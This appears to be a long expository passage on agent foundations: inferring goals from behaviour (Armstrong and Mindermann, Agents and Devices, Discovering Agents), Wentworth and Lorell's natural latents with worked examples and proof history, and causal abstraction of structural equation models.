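A cell that wastes information might be bad at finding sugar, or it might be good at something slightly different, such as finding sugar while using little energy on sensing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't settle such questions.

They describe an agent as a pair. The reward function R gives a number to each action in each state, and the planner p turns a reward function into a policy. All of the agent's skill, bias and error belongs to the planner. A pair explains a policy π if p(R) = π. For any planner p, they define an opposite planner −p, which does with R what p would do with −R. Then

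(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

so reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged. There is also an indifferent planner, which produces π whatever reward function it gets, and which therefore explains π with a reward of zero everywhere.

Take a thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 °C and off otherwise. At 18 °C, three pairs explain what it does:

| Planner | Reward for heating | Reward for staying off | Choice |
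|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Heating |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Heating |
| Indifferent: always follows the thermostat's rule | 0 | 0 | Heating |

The same construction works at every temperature. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching for longer can't help. Whatever policy a helper chooses, there is some reward function that fits the evidence and under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half as much as the worst possible choice could.

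Preferring the simplest pair of planner and reward function is not enough to identify a person's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose the simplest pair that explains a woman's behaviour takes a million bits. Applying its planner to its reward function gives her policy, so a program for the policy is barely longer. Adding "follow this policy whatever the reward, and set the reward to zero" takes few extra bits. If all these steps take 200 bits, the resulting indifferent pair needs at most 1,000,200 bits, so it is almost as simple as the simplest pair. Reversing a pair also adds few bits, so a preference for simplicity doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

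Program length again depends on the language, and somebody could design a language that expresses the right pair in a single character. This would give little help in finding the pair, since the designer would have to know it already. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the steps above are short.

They also conjecture that the pair people would endorse is more complex than the degenerate ones, because a realistic planner has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of participants' social security numbers affected what participants would pay for goods, and the planner would have to specify why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. A particular division into goals and mistakes therefore seems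 to contain information that the policy doesn't. The problem of opposite goals doesn't depend on this conjecture.

People nevertheless judge one another's goals all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these beliefs didn't come from observation alone. They call these beliefs normative assumptions.

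This result limits what a theory of abstraction could do. The set-up already includes a list of states, a list of actions and a known boundary between the agent and its environment, so even an observer with all the right higher-level variables can't separate the goal from the planner by watching behaviour.

A physical simulation includes a system's internal parts as well as its behaviour. A thermostat contains a part that responds to temperature and a setting for the threshold, and the indifferent planner with zero reward explains neither. These parts don't settle the sign of the reward, however, because a device that hates 20 °C and always chooses the worst means to its end could have the same ones. The modest assumption that agents usually do better than the worst they could do by their own standards rules out that case. An assumption that sorts a person's odd choices into mistakes and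 unusual tastes is much harder to find. Looking inside a brain might help, but only once someone can say which of its physical variables represent rewards.

### Agents and devices

*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) uses a very broad working definition, which counts all living organisms, including bacteria, as agents and allows any agent to have any goal. The paper adds that a narrower definition, under which only humans are agents, would be enough for its arguments. The working definition can't help much with a borderline case like the thermostat.

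Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, replace the yes-or-no question with a probability. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that people explain some systems by their mechanism and others by their beliefs and desires. A "device" is a direct rule from inputs to outputs. An "agent" is a goal together with a planner that mostly takes the best actions for it. Let M_d be the average probability that all the device descriptions give to the observed outputs, weighted by how plausible each description was beforehand, and let M_g be the same for the agents. If the two kinds of explanation start out equally likely, then

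P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. The neural network that picks AlphaGo's moves is an agent, because its mechanism is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. A thermostat is borderline, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

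They tested the idea on a triangle that moves around a small maze with four coloured balloons. The possible devices react only to the cell in front of them and their own last move, while the possible agents each have the goal of reaching one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 900 to 1 that it was an agent. Even when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, the odds were nearly 100,000 to 1 that it was an agent.

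In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for the green one. If agents could have only one fixed goal, the figures favoured a device by about a trillion to 1. If agents could change goals along the way, the figures favoured an agent by about 700 trillion to 1. The path was the same in both cases, so the result depended on whether the observer allowed agents to change goals. The maze test has a similar limitation. It classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device, but "stay near the wall" wasn't among the four goals an agent could have.

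Allowing every computable device and goal would remove this limitation but create another. One of the possible devices would then consist of a planner and a goal. Its description would be longer than the matching agent's by only a fixed number of bits, say k, so the odds in favour of an agent could never exceed about 2ᵏ, however long anyone observed the system. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for their computing time, which greatly weakens the effect.

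They explicitly assume "a clearly identified system" with a sequence of inputs and outputs. In the maze, the triangle is already separate from its surroundings, and the cells and balloons are labeled. Someone with only the microstates of a pond would need to find the bacterium, its sensors and its movements before using the formula.

### A thermostat in two causal models

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent, roughly, if it would change its policy when its actions came to have different effects. The paper uses this definition to derive an algorithm that can find agents in data. The definition uses a causal model, and which systems count as agents can depend on the variables in that model.

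Suppose a thermostat closes its switch below 20 °C, and closing the switch warms the room by one degree a minute. Somebody then replaces the heater with a cooler, so that closing the switch cools the room by one degree a minute. At 19 °C the thermostat closes the switch, and ten minutes later the room is at 9 °C with the switch still closed. A model that contains only the temperature, the switch and the switch's effect has no agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, because the thermostat's rule stays the same when the effect changes.

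Now add a variable for the wiring. An installer tests each thermostat and reverses the wiring if the room moves away from 20 °C. In this model, changing the effect of the switch does change the rule:

| Variables in the model | Rule with a heater | Rule with a cooler | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, switch, effect of the switch | Close below 20 °C | Close below 20 °C | No |
| The same, plus the wiring set by the installer | Close below 20 °C | Close above 20 °C | Yes |

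Both models contain the same thermostat, but the larger one also includes the process that shaped it. In that model, one could reasonably call the installer the agent, or the installer and the thermostat together. The same choice arises with bacteria. If the sugar in a pond became poisonous, a single cell would probably keep swimming towards it, but its descendants might evolve over many generations to swim away.

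The thermostat's beliefs and goal also depend on the choice of variables. Suppose a candle next to the sensor keeps it at 25 °C while the rest of the room cools to 12 °C. If the thermostat's goal is about the room, it falsely believes that the room is too warm and is failing to achieve its goal. If its goal is about the sensor, it correctly believes that the sensor is too warm and is doing all it can by keeping the heating off. This is an instance of the pointers problem in which we can't ask the device which variable its goal is about.

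### A market with no utility function

*Agents and Devices* defines an agent as a system that mostly maximises one utility function, which may be the wrong thing to look for. Wentworth told AXRP that he tried to find the utility function of a financial market. In theory, nobody can reliably extract money from an efficient market, and coherence theorems seem to imply that a trader with this property maximises expected utility. He then found an economics result showing that even an ideal market may have no utility function, because its preferences can depend on how it reached its present holdings.

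For example, suppose Ann always keeps three-quarters of her wealth in Apple shares and the rest in Google shares, while Ben does the reverse. Together they own 150 shares of each. If they are equally rich, an Apple share trades for one Google share. If earlier trades have left Ann with five-sixths of the wealth, an Apple share trades for two Google shares. Their total holdings are the same in both cases, so no utility function of those totals can explain both prices.

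Adding the distribution of wealth to the description removes the path dependence, because that distribution determines the price, but the market still isn't a single maximiser. Wentworth concludes that the coherence theorems contain a hidden assumption and that researchers should revise their idea of an ideal agent to fit cases like this. If he is right, a function that searches a simulation for utility maximisers would miss some of the systems people most readily describe as having goals.

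### Is agency relative to a frame?

The dependence on variables could be a permanent feature of agency. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that measuring a system's agency always requires a reference frame, meaning a set of prior commitments. They take an agent to be a system that has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these properties depends on a choice by the observer.

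Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick shows why an agent's boundary can be hard to draw, since the stick may or may not count as part of the person depending on what the person is doing with it. Whether a system originates its actions depends on the choice of causal variables, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. Any behaviour fits some goal, so the observer needs a further principle to rule out, for example, that a rock wants to convince everyone it is a rock. A thermostat's output changes with the temperature but its rule never changes, so whether it counts as adaptive depends on which of the two the observer considers.

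The examples are good evidence that agency depends on the choice of frame, but they don't establish the stronger claim by Abel and colleagues that this choice is arbitrary. Abel and colleagues leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof to future work. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible criterion. If some frames predict much better than others, the choice isn't arbitrary for anyone who wants to predict.

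A theory of abstraction might supply such a principle for the boundary and the causal variables. One possible boundary for a bacterium follows its membrane, and another cuts the cell in half. To predict what happens inside the membrane for the next second, an observer needs to know about the molecules that reach or cross it. To predict what happens in half the cell, the observer must also track everything that drifts or reacts across the cut. The membrane is therefore a better boundary for both a human and an alien, just as energy and volume summarize a gas better than the position of one atom does.

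Such a theory could still identify several boundaries. Wentworth's *The E-Coli Test for AI Alignment* asks readers to imagine that they have to satisfy the values of four or five bacteria on a slide. Wentworth attributes the goal of reproducing as much as possible to the evolutionary process, and says the cells contain fixed rules that approximated this goal in the environments where they evolved. One commenter asked whether the values belong to each cell, to the group or to the whole ecosystem. There could be several good answers without the choice being arbitrary if the theory specified the scale at which each applies. The thermostat's two models are compatible because its rule doesn't adapt over ten minutes but does adapt over a period that includes a visit from the installer.

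Another commenter thought that a correct function for finding a system's desires should be undefined for a bacterium. This is reasonable, since any such function has to allow for systems that contain no agent, but it also shows how little agreement there is about the test cases. A further objection was that people can compare slightly wiser versions of themselves and say which one they would trust, while bacteria can't begin such a process, so failing with bacteria proves little about people. Wentworth answered that anyone who lacks the tools to think about a single cell's values presumably also lacks the tools to check where that process would lead.

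A theory of abstraction seems less able to settle the commitments about goals and adaptation. It could supply the variables for stating a goal, such as "sugar" or "room temperature". But Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair uses the same variables as the original, so some assumption about how well agents usually achieve their goals has to come from outside the theory.

There may also be no single function to find. *We are confused about agency* compares agency with biological life, which has common principles such as evolution but many different mechanisms. Its author thinks that decision theory, economics, learning theory and related fields already explain most of what agency is, and expects different models to suit different aspects of agents with limited computing power. One critic replied that people could have said the same of biology before Darwin, and that even a biologist in 1900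 lacked basic concepts, such as the networks through which genes regulate one another. Another argued that a theory of limited agents should become the theory of ideal agents as the limits disappear. The author answered that this describes what a clean theory would look like but doesn't show that one exists.

The comparison with life seems fair, and it weakens the hope for one definition that covers thermostats, bacteria and markets. It is a weaker argument against searching for higher-level variables, because separate theories for each kind of agent would still need them. The same essay says researchers remain confused about what it would mean for a powerful learning algorithm to have a human-readable knowledge base, and suggests that a theory of communication and concepts may help.

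## Natural latents: a condition under which two agents' concepts match

Attempts so far to define agents and values have required someone to supply the higher-level variables by hand. Wentworth's proposal for finding these variables starts with the quantities that persist over distance and time. Most details of a physical system soon stop affecting anything far away, so a distant observer can ignore them. The few quantities that still matter are good candidates for a higher-level description.

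### What survives a long chain of steps

In the party game Telephone, players pass a whispered message down a line. Suppose the message is one fair bit and each player mishears it 1 per cent of the time. After one whisper, 0.92 bits of information about the original remain. After 100 whispers, the last player has the correct bit only 57 per cent of the time, and about 0.013 bits of information remain. The information lasts down a very long line only if almost nobody mishears the message.

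Wentworth generalises this in *The Telephone Theorem*. Let M₀ be the original message and Mₙ the version after n steps, where each version depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. Processing a message can't add information about its source, so

I(M₀; M₁) ≥ I(M₀; M₂) ≥ I(M₀; M₃) ≥ … ≥ 0

A quantity that never rises and never drops below zero must approach a limit. Once it is close to the limit, each further step can reduce it only slightly. Whatever information survives in the long run therefore passes through the later steps with almost no loss.

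Perfect transmission takes a particular form. Let fₙ(Mₙ) stand for the beliefs about M₀ that an ideal observer would have after seeing Mₙ. Someone who saw both Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ would hold the beliefs fₙ(Mₙ), because Mₙ₊₁ depends on M₀ only through Mₙ. If Mₙ₊₁ has lost nothing, the same person would also hold the beliefs fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁). So, with probability 1,

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁)

Wentworth calls such an equation a deterministic constraint. If players garble the words but always keep the number of words, that number satisfies one.

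A physical influence has to pass through whatever lies between its source and the thing it affects, so Wentworth treats the world as a game of this kind. Heat from a toaster reaches a distant thermometer through successive layers of air. For gas in a closed box, the layers can be snapshots of all the molecules at successive times. The energy, number of molecules and volume stay the same from layer to layer because they are conserved, while collisions erase the other information about the earlier state.

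Suppose that at each tick, a randomly chosen pair of neighbouring cells in the 100-cell box swaps contents. The first snapshot contains 100 bits. The swaps never change how many cells are full, but they gradually scramble which ones are. After a long time, a snapshot contains about 4.4 bits of information about the first one, which is the entropy of the number of full cells.

The random swaps are essential because a perfectly informed observer of an isolated classical gas could work out every earlier state and would lose no information. The argument requires an observer with at least a little uncertainty. The 2025 update of *The Plan* predicts that even a superintelligence would have some uncertainty about a real gas. Each layer must also cover every route by which information can pass to later layers. If a player can go back and ask for the word again, the layer must include the speaker's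 memory.

The constraints need to hold only in the limit, so they allow noisy copying. Suppose somebody cuts two new pieces of string to match an old one, throws the old one away, and repeats this with each new piece, making an independent error of about 1 mm in every cut. After ten rounds there are 1,024 strings, and any one of them is typically off by 3.2 mm. Their average is off by only about 1 mm, and further rounds barely change it, so the average carries information about the original length even though no single string does.

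One commenter found the mathematics almost tautological, because the variable that the proof constructs is the observer's full set of beliefs about the source, which is obviously enough to predict the source. The theorem doesn't provide a method for finding the kind of variable one wants, such as a temperature or a length. It also fixes M₀, the thing to predict, whereas a useful summary of a nearby object should help to predict many different distant things. These points are fair, but the theorem helps in practice by narrowing the search, because looking for nearly conserved quantities between neighbouring layers is much easier than computing the long-range effects of every detail.

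### Two agents with the same predictions

A quantity that persists in a gas can be measured in many places. Any small region gives nearly the same temperature reading, and so does the same region a minute later. Wentworth and David Lorell use this redundancy to ask when two agents must share a concept.

Two models can agree on every prediction and have nothing in common internally, a difficulty the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice explains a long list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. Alice's model has a variable for the die's bias, and the question is whether anything in Bob's network has to correspond to it.

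*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) divides the observables into two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as the first hundred numbers and the next hundred. Two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂, but they use different latent variables to explain them. Alice wants to be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses.

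The answer uses two conditions on a latent Λ. The first, mediation, requires the parts to be conditionally independent given Λ. For example, batches of rolls of a die are independent once the die's bias is known. The error in this condition is the information the parts still share given Λ, I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).

Redundancy requires each part alone to determine the latent, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The colour of a bicycle is roughly redundant over small patches of it in a photo, since any one patch shows the colour. The error is the uncertainty about Λ remaining after seeing one part, H(Λ | X₁) or H(Λ | X₂).

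A natural latent satisfies both conditions over the same parts. For example, suppose two lottery tickets for the same draw each show its date and a number picked independently at random. The date can be read from either ticket, and once it is known, neither ticket gives any further information about the other, so the date is an exact natural latent. The die's bias is not a natural latent over two single rolls, because one roll gives little information about it.

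An exact natural latent therefore exists only if f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) always holds and the common value accounts for all the information the parts share. This equation has the same form as the deterministic constraint in the Telephone Theorem. Mediation also requires that the parts share no other information.

### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem is that if Λ mediates between the parts and another variable R is redundant over them, then Λ determines R. In the exact case, R equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Since both equal R, R is independent of itself given Λ, which means that R can't vary once Λ is fixed.

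Intuitively, information can get from one part to the other only through Λ. Both parts contain R, so Λ must contain it as well.

When the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up. Let ε be the mediation error of Λ, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the redundancy errors of R for the two parts. Then

H(R | Λ) ≤ I(R; X₂ | Λ) + ε₂ ≤ ε + ε₁ + ε₂

The first step splits the uncertainty about R into the part that X₂ would resolve and the part that would remain, which is at most ε₂. The second step bounds the part X₂ would resolve: anything X₂ reveals about R must come either from the information X₂ shares with X₁, which is at most ε, or from what X₁ leaves undetermined about R, which is at most ε₁.

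Since a natural latent is redundant, every mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. Since it is also a mediator, it determines every redundant variable, so it is the largest redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same parts of a system therefore determine each other, which makes them the same variable under different labels. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* gives an approximate version of this uniqueness result. Wentworth and Lorell take this as a reason to expect different minds to settle on natural latents, since the smallest mediator suits a system with limited storage and the largest redundant variable suits one that must work with some inputs missing.

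### The guarantee in both directions

If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any mediator that Bob uses as his latent. This is one direction of the translation theorem.

For the other direction, suppose that Alice's latent is a mediator and is a function of every mediator Bob might use. Bob might use X₁, which is a mediator because someone who knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob might also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. Her latent is therefore both a mediator and redundant, which makes it natural.

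This half of the theorem depends on allowing Bob to be a very unhelpful agent. An agent that explains the second hundred numbers by listing the first hundred has hardly formed a concept. If there were a principled way to exclude such agents, a weaker condition might give Alice a guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that their condition is the most general one "absent further constraints".

### Two thousand coin flips

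In the paper's numerical example of the central theorem, Carol has a coin whose bias, meaning its probability of heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, since they are independent once the bias is known. The majority in the first batch is nearly redundant, since the first batch determines it exactly and the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it.

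That figure is about what one would expect. A thousand flips determine the bias to within roughly 0.03, so the second batch leaves real uncertainty about the first batch's majority only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. The probability of this is about 0.06, and the uncertainty is then about 1 bit.

If we allow an error of 0.058 bits for each part, then by the theorem the bias determines the majority to within 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. Treating the two parts separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, because one of the redundancy errors is zero. With that much uncertainty about a yes-or-no result, the best guess is wrong at most 3 per cent of the time.

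The majority isn't a natural latent, however, because it is a poor mediator. Each batch is good evidence of how strongly the coin is biased, and the two batches share about 3.9 bits in total. The majority accounts for less than one of them. Carol could take a finer label from her first batch, such as which of ten equal bands the percentage of heads falls into, or the exact number of heads:

| Label from the first batch | Uncertainty left by the second batch | Shared information left unexplained |
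|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.06 bits | 2.9 bits |
| Ten bands | 0.4 bits | 1.0 bits |
| Exact number of heads | 6.1 bits | 0 bits |

A finer label explains more, but the two batches give different labels more often. With a million flips in each batch, Carol could use much narrower bands, but she would face the same trade-off at that scale. The errors would shrink only relative to the total information the batches share, which would then be about 8.9 bits. Similarly, the temperatures of two regions of a gas match in the first several digits and differ in later ones, so temperature is a natural latent only up to some level of precision.

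The choice of parts also affects the errors. Wentworth and Lorell's proven bound gets worse as the number of parts grows, so they recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 rather than as 1,000 separate observables.

### Two lawns that usually match

Some systems have no useful natural latent. Suppose two neighbours' lawns are each wet on half of all mornings and match on 90 per cent of mornings. An exactly redundant variable must satisfy f₁(left lawn) = f₂(right lawn) every morning. All four combinations of wet and dry sometimes occur, so f₁(wet) and f₁(dry) must each equal both f₂(wet) and f₂(dry). The variable is therefore constant and leaves all of the mutual information between the lawns, about 0.53 bits, unexplained.

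Alice and Bob can now make identical predictions with latents that don't match. Alice treats the left lawn as the underlying fact and the right lawn as a copy that is wrong one time in ten, and Bob does the reverse. Both latents are perfect mediators, but they differ on one morning in ten, and neither is a function of the other.

Using more lawns solves this particular problem. The same figures fit a model in which it rains on half of all nights and each lawn independently matches the weather about 94.7 per cent of the time. Observing one lawn leaves 0.30 bits of uncertainty about the rain, but observing five leaves only about 0.008 bits. If X₁ is five lawns on one side of the street and X₂ is five on the other, the rain mediates exactly and is very nearly redundant. Overnight rain is therefore an excellent natural latent over the two rows of lawns, although it is a poor one over two single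 lawns.

### What the theorem offers the earlier problems

Suppose the gardener's variable for health is a natural latent over two kinds of evidence: how her tree looks this summer and how much fruit it bears next year. A machine has variables only for cells and chemicals, but it makes the same predictions about both kinds of evidence, and its variables fully account for the connection between them. Those variables must then determine health. The pointers problem is to find a map from her variable to the machine's, and here the theorem guarantees that one exists, even though nobody designed the machine to have it.

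*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies the theorem in the other direction. Researchers might find activations in Bob's network that they can estimate accurately from either set of a hundred numbers alone. The bias in Alice's model must determine those activations, even if they record only how often the die shows a 1 or a 2.

The theorem also applies to some ontological crises. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and a new theory explains all the interactions between them, then the new theory's latents determine any natural latent of the old one. Scientists could therefore check that a concept will carry over before anyone has thought of the next theory, whereas de Blanc's translation method requires both models.

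These results require Alice and Bob to agree on how to divide the world into parts, and the paper doesn't explain where that division comes from. The choice of parts matters in the gardener example. If X₁ and X₂ are two photographs of the leaves, the natural latent over them is closer to leaf colour than to health, and a machine that maximised it would paint the leaves. A commenter on *Why Care About Natural Latents?* raised a similar worry and compared the problem to wireheading.

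Alice and Bob must also make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they can disagree about everything else and can have learned from different sources. This requirement is awkward when people most need a map. For instance, the machine and the gardener disagree about the fertiliser that rots the roots.

Finally, the theorem requires Bob's latents to mediate between X₁ and X₂. A system that had memorised the probability of every combination of X₁ and X₂ would predict perfectly without any latent that explained the connection between them, so the theorem would imply nothing about its internal variables.

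Even when all three assumptions hold, the theorem proves only that a function exists. Bob's network might store the bias in a scrambled form that nobody could decode in practice. A small error in bits is also an average over the situations both agents expect, just as the cheap sensor's error was averaged over randomly filled boxes. A translation that fails 3 per cent of the time may fail in exactly the cases an optimiser would select.

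### Stochastic and deterministic latents

Wentworth and Lorell originally used a weaker form of redundancy. It requires only that someone who has seen one part learns nothing more about the latent from the other:

I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε

A latent that satisfies both this condition and mediation is a stochastic natural latent. In the stronger version, a deterministic natural latent, each part nearly determines Λ. For example, the temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether a person has goose pimples. Suppose that observing both gives no more information about the temperature than observing either one. The temperature could then be a stochastic natural latent, although neither observation reveals its exact value. The deterministic counterpart would be whether the temperature is on the side of the threshold where the mirror fogs. As a commenter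 noted, the example works only if the mirror and the skin change at nearly the same temperature.

Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, because researchers can search for three variables that each mediate between the other two. But they give a weaker guarantee. In a March 2025 version of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell could show only that one agent's latent was a stochastic function of the other's, meaning that Bob's latent determined the probability of each value of Alice's latent, but not which value it took. When they announced the rewritten *Natural Latents*, they called the earlier attempt mediocre, mainly for this reason.

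They suspected that the choice between the stochastic and deterministic definitions made little difference to which systems have natural latents. This is easy to show in the exact case. An exact stochastic natural latent exists only if the values of X₁ and X₂ sort into matching blocks, with X₁ and X₂ independent within each block. The block's label is then a deterministic natural latent. Adding random noise to the label gives a latent that still meets the stochastic definition but not the deterministic one.

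For the approximate case, Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty in April 2025 and published their own proof in August, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred and Jeremy report that they spent about 20 hours working through the proof and found a fatal flaw, a step that can introduce an unlimited amount of error. They still believed the claim was true. In their numerical searches over pairs of two-valued variables, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. For three-valued variables, the largest reliable ratios were around 1.79.

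The two lawns show how such a gap arises. A constant label has a total error of 0.53 bits, and a label that copies one lawn, which is the best deterministic option, has an error of 0.47 bits. A noisy label that matches the lawns 96 per cent of the time when they agree, and is wet or dry at random when they differ, does better. Its two stochastic redundancy errors are about 0.10 bits each and its mediation error is about 0.06, for a total of about 0.27. The best deterministic label's error is about 1.75 times that.

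Alfred and Jeremy hoped to show that no stochastic latent can do much better than the best of the constant and copied labels, but a commenter gave a counterexample. Two strings of 200 random bits have identical first halves and independent second halves. The common half is a natural latent with no error, while the constant and both copies have an error of 100 bits each.

In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof, produced with the help of large language models in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It shows that the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Other people have since reduced the factor to 96, and numerical evidence suggests the true value is about 2. This settles the question in principle, but even 96 is too large for most uses. A stochastic error of 0.01 bits would guarantee only that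 the best deterministic error is at most 0.96 bits, and in the two lawns example even a constant label has a smaller error than that.

The result also limits only the total error, not the mediation and redundancy errors separately. For example, a label that is blank on 99 mornings out of 100, chosen at random, and otherwise copies the left lawn has a mediation error of 0.526 bits and redundancy errors that add up to about 0.005 bits. A deterministic label with a mediation error at least as low can't be constant, and every non-constant deterministic label has redundancy errors of at least 0.47 bits, about a hundred times as large. This ratio grows without limit as the blanks become more frequent.

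### Gaps on the physical side

Wentworth and Lorell describe natural latents as a starting point, not a finished theory. The 2025 update of *The Plan* distinguishes between work that starts from physical systems and work that starts from trained neural networks, and lists several problems that remain in the former.

The theory identifies which information passes between parts of a system, but it doesn't specify how to represent that information. Temperature in degrees, the cube of that number and an encrypted version of it are all the same natural latent, although only the first is convenient. Wentworth and Lorell note that almost every technical diagram, from electronic circuits to dependency graphs, consists of boxes joined by lines, a form mathematicians call a string diagram. They want to know whether every natural higher-level description can take this form, and why.

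One reader suspects that the format reflects human limitations. Nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98 °C rather than −96 °C, because it would need too many arrows for a person to follow. If this is right, the popularity of such diagrams is evidence about people, not about the systems they study. Another reader replied that rougher explanations might get fairly close to the right temperature, which would leave some room for a natural description of methanol's freezing too.

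The conditions also don't provide higher-level laws. They might pick out voltage and current as the variables for a circuit, but they don't give the equation that relates the two, or a general method for deriving such equations from the lower level.

There is also no efficient way to generate typical low-level details from a higher-level description. Someone who knows the temperature of a gas might want to generate a realistic arrangement of molecules in one small region. That arrangement depends on the molecules at the region's edge, so they would first need to generate those realistically, and nobody has a general method for that either. An agent whose utility depends on higher-level variables has a related problem, because it needs to know which microstates would count as success.

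### Objects and categories

Distinguishing particular objects from general concepts is elementary in the formal study of meaning. The reader who complained that the theory lumps them together blames how the theory was developed. This reader thinks Wentworth and Lorell jump from a few examples to the most general principles, whereas Francis Bacon advised scientists to generalize from particulars in small steps. A second reader doubts that there is a formula for good concepts, any more than there is one for a strong economy, because both depend on many separate ideas.

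The first complaint points to a real gap in the definition. The word "oak" involves at least three different latents. The genome of one oak is roughly redundant over samples of its cells. General facts about oaks, such as the usual shape of their leaves, are redundant over different groups of oaks. Whether a plant is an oak is redundant over its leaves, bark and acorns. The definition covers each of these latents with a different choice of parts, but it doesn't determine how the latents are related or which one somebody means.

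Wentworth and Lorell had acknowledged part of this earlier in *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, which predicts that everyday concepts will turn out to be structures made of several latents, each natural under different conditions. They were then working on a simple clustering model with two sets of latents, each natural given the other. For oaks, the general facts would be natural over different trees given each tree's species, and a tree's species would be natural over its features given the general facts.

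The 2025 update reports that the conditions can now pick out some particular clusterings and, to some extent, the division of an electronic circuit into wires and transistors. This answers the charge that the framework has no room for categories, but someone still has to choose which evidence to use. Clustering plants by trunk and height would put oaks with pines, as people do when they call both trees, but clustering by DNA would put oaks closer to strawberry plants, which are more closely related to them.

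## Other formal definitions of higher-level variables

The definition of a natural latent uses only probabilities, whereas causal abstraction starts from what would happen if somebody changed part of the system. Three newer approaches concern, respectively, how well a level of description predicts its own future, how efficiently it can be used to answer questions, and how variables can depend on one another by definition. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* groups work on these three approaches and natural latents into one research agenda, with an estimated one to ten full-time-equivalent researchers.

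### Total cholesterol and the square

Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but experiments with diets that changed it gave conflicting results. In some, a higher total increased the risk, and in others it reduced it. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, trace the conflict to the two components of the total. On the medical consensus they cite, LDL cholesterol is harmful and HDL is protective, so the effect of raising the total depends on which component a diet raises. Suppose a patient's risk index is simply LDL minus HDL:

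| Diet | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 120 | 50 | 170 | 70 |
| Raises LDL | 140 | 50 | 190 | 90 |
| Raises HDL | 120 | 70 | 190 | 50 |

In a model that contains only the total and the risk, both diets are the same intervention, "set the total to 190". The model predicts the same risk for both, and so must be wrong about at least one of them.

The general definition compares two causal models. Each has variables, equations that determine their values, and a list of allowed interventions that fix some variables at chosen values. A map τ turns low-level states into high-level ones, and a map ω does the same for interventions. The high-level model is faithful if both routes around this square lead to the same result:

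```
low-level state   --- intervene --->   new low-level state
       |                                       |
   abstract                                abstract
       v                                       v
high-level state  --- intervene --->   new high-level state
```

When the models involve chance, the two routes must lead to the same probabilities. For every allowed intervention i,

τ(P_low given do(i)) = P_high given do(ω(i))

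Rubenstein and colleagues call a high-level model with this property an exact transformation of the low-level one. They also require every high-level intervention to correspond to at least one low-level intervention. Finally, they require ω to preserve order, meaning that if one low-level intervention only adds a step to another, its high-level counterpart must not contradict the other's. Suppose someone has £1 in one bank account and an unknown amount in another. Emptying the second account sets her total to £1, and emptying both sets it to £0. Emptying both only adds a step to emptying the second, but "set the total to £0" contradicts "set the total to £1". A model of the total that allows both interventions is therefore not an exact transformation.

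Averages do work in some systems. Suppose two taps feed two tanks. The first sends 70 per cent of its water to tank A and 30 per cent to tank B, and the second sends 20 per cent to A and 80 per cent to B. Then the average inflow to the tanks equals the average flow from the taps, however the flow is divided between them. If the second tap leaked half its water, the average flow would no longer determine the average inflow. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a general version for n causes and m effects with linear equations. If every cause has the same total influence a on the effects, then

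average effect = (a·n/m) × average cause + noise

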